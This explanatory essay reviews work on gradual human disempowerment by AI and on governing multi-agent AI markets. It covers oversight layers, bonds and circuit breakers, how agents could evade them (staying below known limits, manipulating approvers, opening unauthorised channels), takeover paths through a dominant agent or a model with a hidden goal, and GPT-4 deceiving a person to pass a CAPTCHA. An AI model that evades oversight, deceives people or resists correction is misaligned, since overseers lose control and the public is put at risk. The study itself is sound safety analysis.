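Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology could be cruel and still spread, but one that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, developers trained later models on the web, and a short prompt can now bring out the character even in other companies' models. The harm was small, and Sydney spread largely because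 people found it fascinating. The example therefore shows that models can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not that the pattern could survive without a human audience.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore listen less to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Automated police and weapons would also replace the people who can refuse an order.

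The state could try to prevent poverty by taxing the AI companies and giving the money to its citizens, but this would make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic fix relies more on politics just as politics is weakening. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence voters and ministers. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, and each system might do exactly what its user asked.

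### What owners, voters and laws can do

Critics can reply that people have formal powers that don't depend on being useful. Shareholders can replace a company's directors without working there. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil, and it has remained one. So a state whose institutions are already strong can keep serving its citizens when new wealth makes it less dependent on their taxes.

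These cases are encouraging, but none is a full test. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norwegians still run Norway. Ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages. A shareholder's vote is also worth little if she can only understand what the company is doing through reports written by its own AI.

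The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories of gradual decline leave out opposition. In them, each loss of human influence leads to the next, and nobody organises a strike, passes a ban or starts a movement that changes the direction. He also points out that people act on their expectations. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of superintelligence could disrupt society in the same way before any superintelligence exists. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

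Jedlička is right that resistance deserves a larger part in these forecasts. But his criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether culture, markets and states could restrain one another, and who propose taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight. They expect such limits to work only temporarily, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more profit it costs them, and because countries that refuse the rule may become the most powerful. The pauses at AI laboratories in 2026 fit both accounts, since alarm did make companies stop, but only briefly so far.

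Schneider compares the danger of growing dependence on chatbots to a frog in slowly heating water, which doesn't notice that it is boiling. She adds in a footnote that a real frog will apparently jump out. Societies have sometimes escaped gradual dangers too, as when governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the manufacturers could develop substitutes, and governments didn't depend on those chemicals to function.

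### Proposed safeguards and their weak points

Most work on AI safety tries to make one system trustworthy. Schneider argues that this work will miss what she and Kyle Kilian call the Megasystem Control Problem, in which services from competing companies may connect and behave in ways that none of the companies planned. She says studying one chatbot to understand such a system is like studying one bird to explain a flock. A developer can release its own chatbot cautiously, watch for odd behaviour and retrain it, but nobody has the authority to do this for a system made of many companies' products.

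One of Schneider's examples is OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which two teams of AI players stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over each other. This shows that competition can produce tactics nobody programmed. But the game is weak evidence that rival products would combine into a larger system, because the researchers set up both the teams and the contest. Her account is more useful for describing the problem than for controlling it.

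Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rules for the markets in which agents would trade. The agents would work in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with guarded connections to the outside. Each would have a permanent transaction record and an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. "Circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading if activity suddenly surged. Agents would pay for harm to others, so one that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee than one that added something new.

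Agents that took on important tasks would also have to deposit a bond, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an insurer's agent gains £1,000 by wrongly refusing a claim, and overseers catch one such refusal in ten. For every ten refusals, the insurer keeps £9,000 from the nine that succeed and loses one bond, so cheating is profitable unless the bond is more than £9,000. If overseers caught half of the refusals, a bond of just over £1,000 would be enough. When detection is poor, bonds must be large, and small insurers may be unable to afford them, so a few large insurers could come to dominate the market.

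These market rules are only the first of four layers of protection. Each agent would also have to meet safety standards before it could join the market. People and software would monitor the network, and laws, insurance and international agreements would provide another layer outside it. Four layers that each miss a tenth of dangerous events would together miss only one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same events. They could easily miss the same events if the agents, the overseers and the monitoring software all ran on the same model.

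Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses:

- An agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every connection to the real world is also a way for harm to get out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, and that a crisis in a partly open one could spread to the ordinary economy.
- People who approve agents' actions may face far more requests than they can read, or agents may manipulate them.
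- Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose less careful ones.
- Agents can learn to stay just below a known limit. Overseers would therefore have to keep some limits secret and change them.
- Whoever runs the central registry and the emergency brakes has a great deal of power. A company, or the network itself, might capture them.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network could be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because overseers can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. This is plausible if the agents use the official channels, but OpenAI's agents opened unauthorised ones in July 2026, so the advantage depends on the sandbox preventing this. The law also offers a precedent, because a court can hold a company liable for a harmful decision that many employees contributed to, without working out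 each person's share of the blame. It might treat a group of agents in the same way.

Evans and colleagues would put more of the effort into institutions. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents. Under what they call institutional alignment, agents would have defined roles, like the judge, lawyers and jury in a courtroom, and the rules of each role would matter more than who filled it. Governments would have their own AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether an official risk assessment was constitutional. Without such systems, they argue, financial regulators with spreadsheets would have to catch collusion between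 trading platforms that use advanced AI.

Separating roles protects well against one corrupt official, but less well if copies of one model are judge, lawyer and jury, since they may all have the same blind spot. Courts also rely on the people in these roles. A judge can lose her reputation, and a clerk may leak a document because he is ashamed of what his office is doing. Kulveit and colleagues see this kind of human discretion as one of the main things that keep governments tied to human interests. Evans and colleagues want people to remain in these institutions, but their proposal doesn't settle who would check the AI auditors once people could no longer follow the audits.

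### How one danger can turn into the other

A collective could produce a dominant agent. In an agent market, the program that assigns tasks also collects information about what every other agent can do. If customers preferred the best such program, it might soon direct most of the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group of agents could also gain enough power to outcompete the rest and then use its resources to resist correction. Overseers who had prepared for a diffuse market would then face something much more like a single opponent. The same would happen if a firm in the production web used its wealth to build a self-improving machine.

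Conversely, a single agent with its own goals might work through human institutions instead of attacking them. It could set up companies, hire people and pay for lobbying, and most of the people helping it wouldn't need to know whom they were working for. Schneider mentions an early, small case in which GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a test that websites use to keep out bots. This would be far easier in a society that had already handed its banks, courts and police to AI, because fewer people would be in a position to notice or refuse. Gradual disempowerment could thus prepare the way for a sudden takeover, even if nothing in the gradual stage was hostile.

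The two cases can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose twenty insurers, their regulator and their banks all use one company's model. Formally, this is a collective with many independent members. But if the model has a hidden goal that it pursues wherever it runs, it may behave like one agent that works for every member.

Some safeguards would help in either case. One is a reliable way to stop an agent and the work it has delegated. If an insurer switched off only its claims agent, forty other agents might still be carrying out that agent's requests hours later, so Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to be able to trace and stop delegated tasks too. Limits on how much computing power one owner or group of agents can gather would hold back both a self-improving machine and a dominant network. Human officers in the police and the army could refuse orders from a rogue agent or from a government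 that no longer needed its citizens.

Testing and correcting individual models is necessary in both cases, but addresses only part of the danger from a collective. Critch would add measures that reduce the pressure to compete, and Kulveit and colleagues would track how much of the economy AI controls. Neither approach would do much to stop a single laboratory from building a machine with the wrong goals.

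A safeguard against one danger can increase the other. A central registry with emergency brakes helps overseers control a large market, but it also gives a dominant agent a single obvious target. Dividing AI between many companies makes it harder for any one system to dominate, but competition between those companies drives the production web. Rules that bind every company equally avoid some of this conflict. If all insurers must prove each year that they can stop their agents and everything those agents have delegated, none of them loses business to a rival by complying, at least within the countries that enforce the rule.
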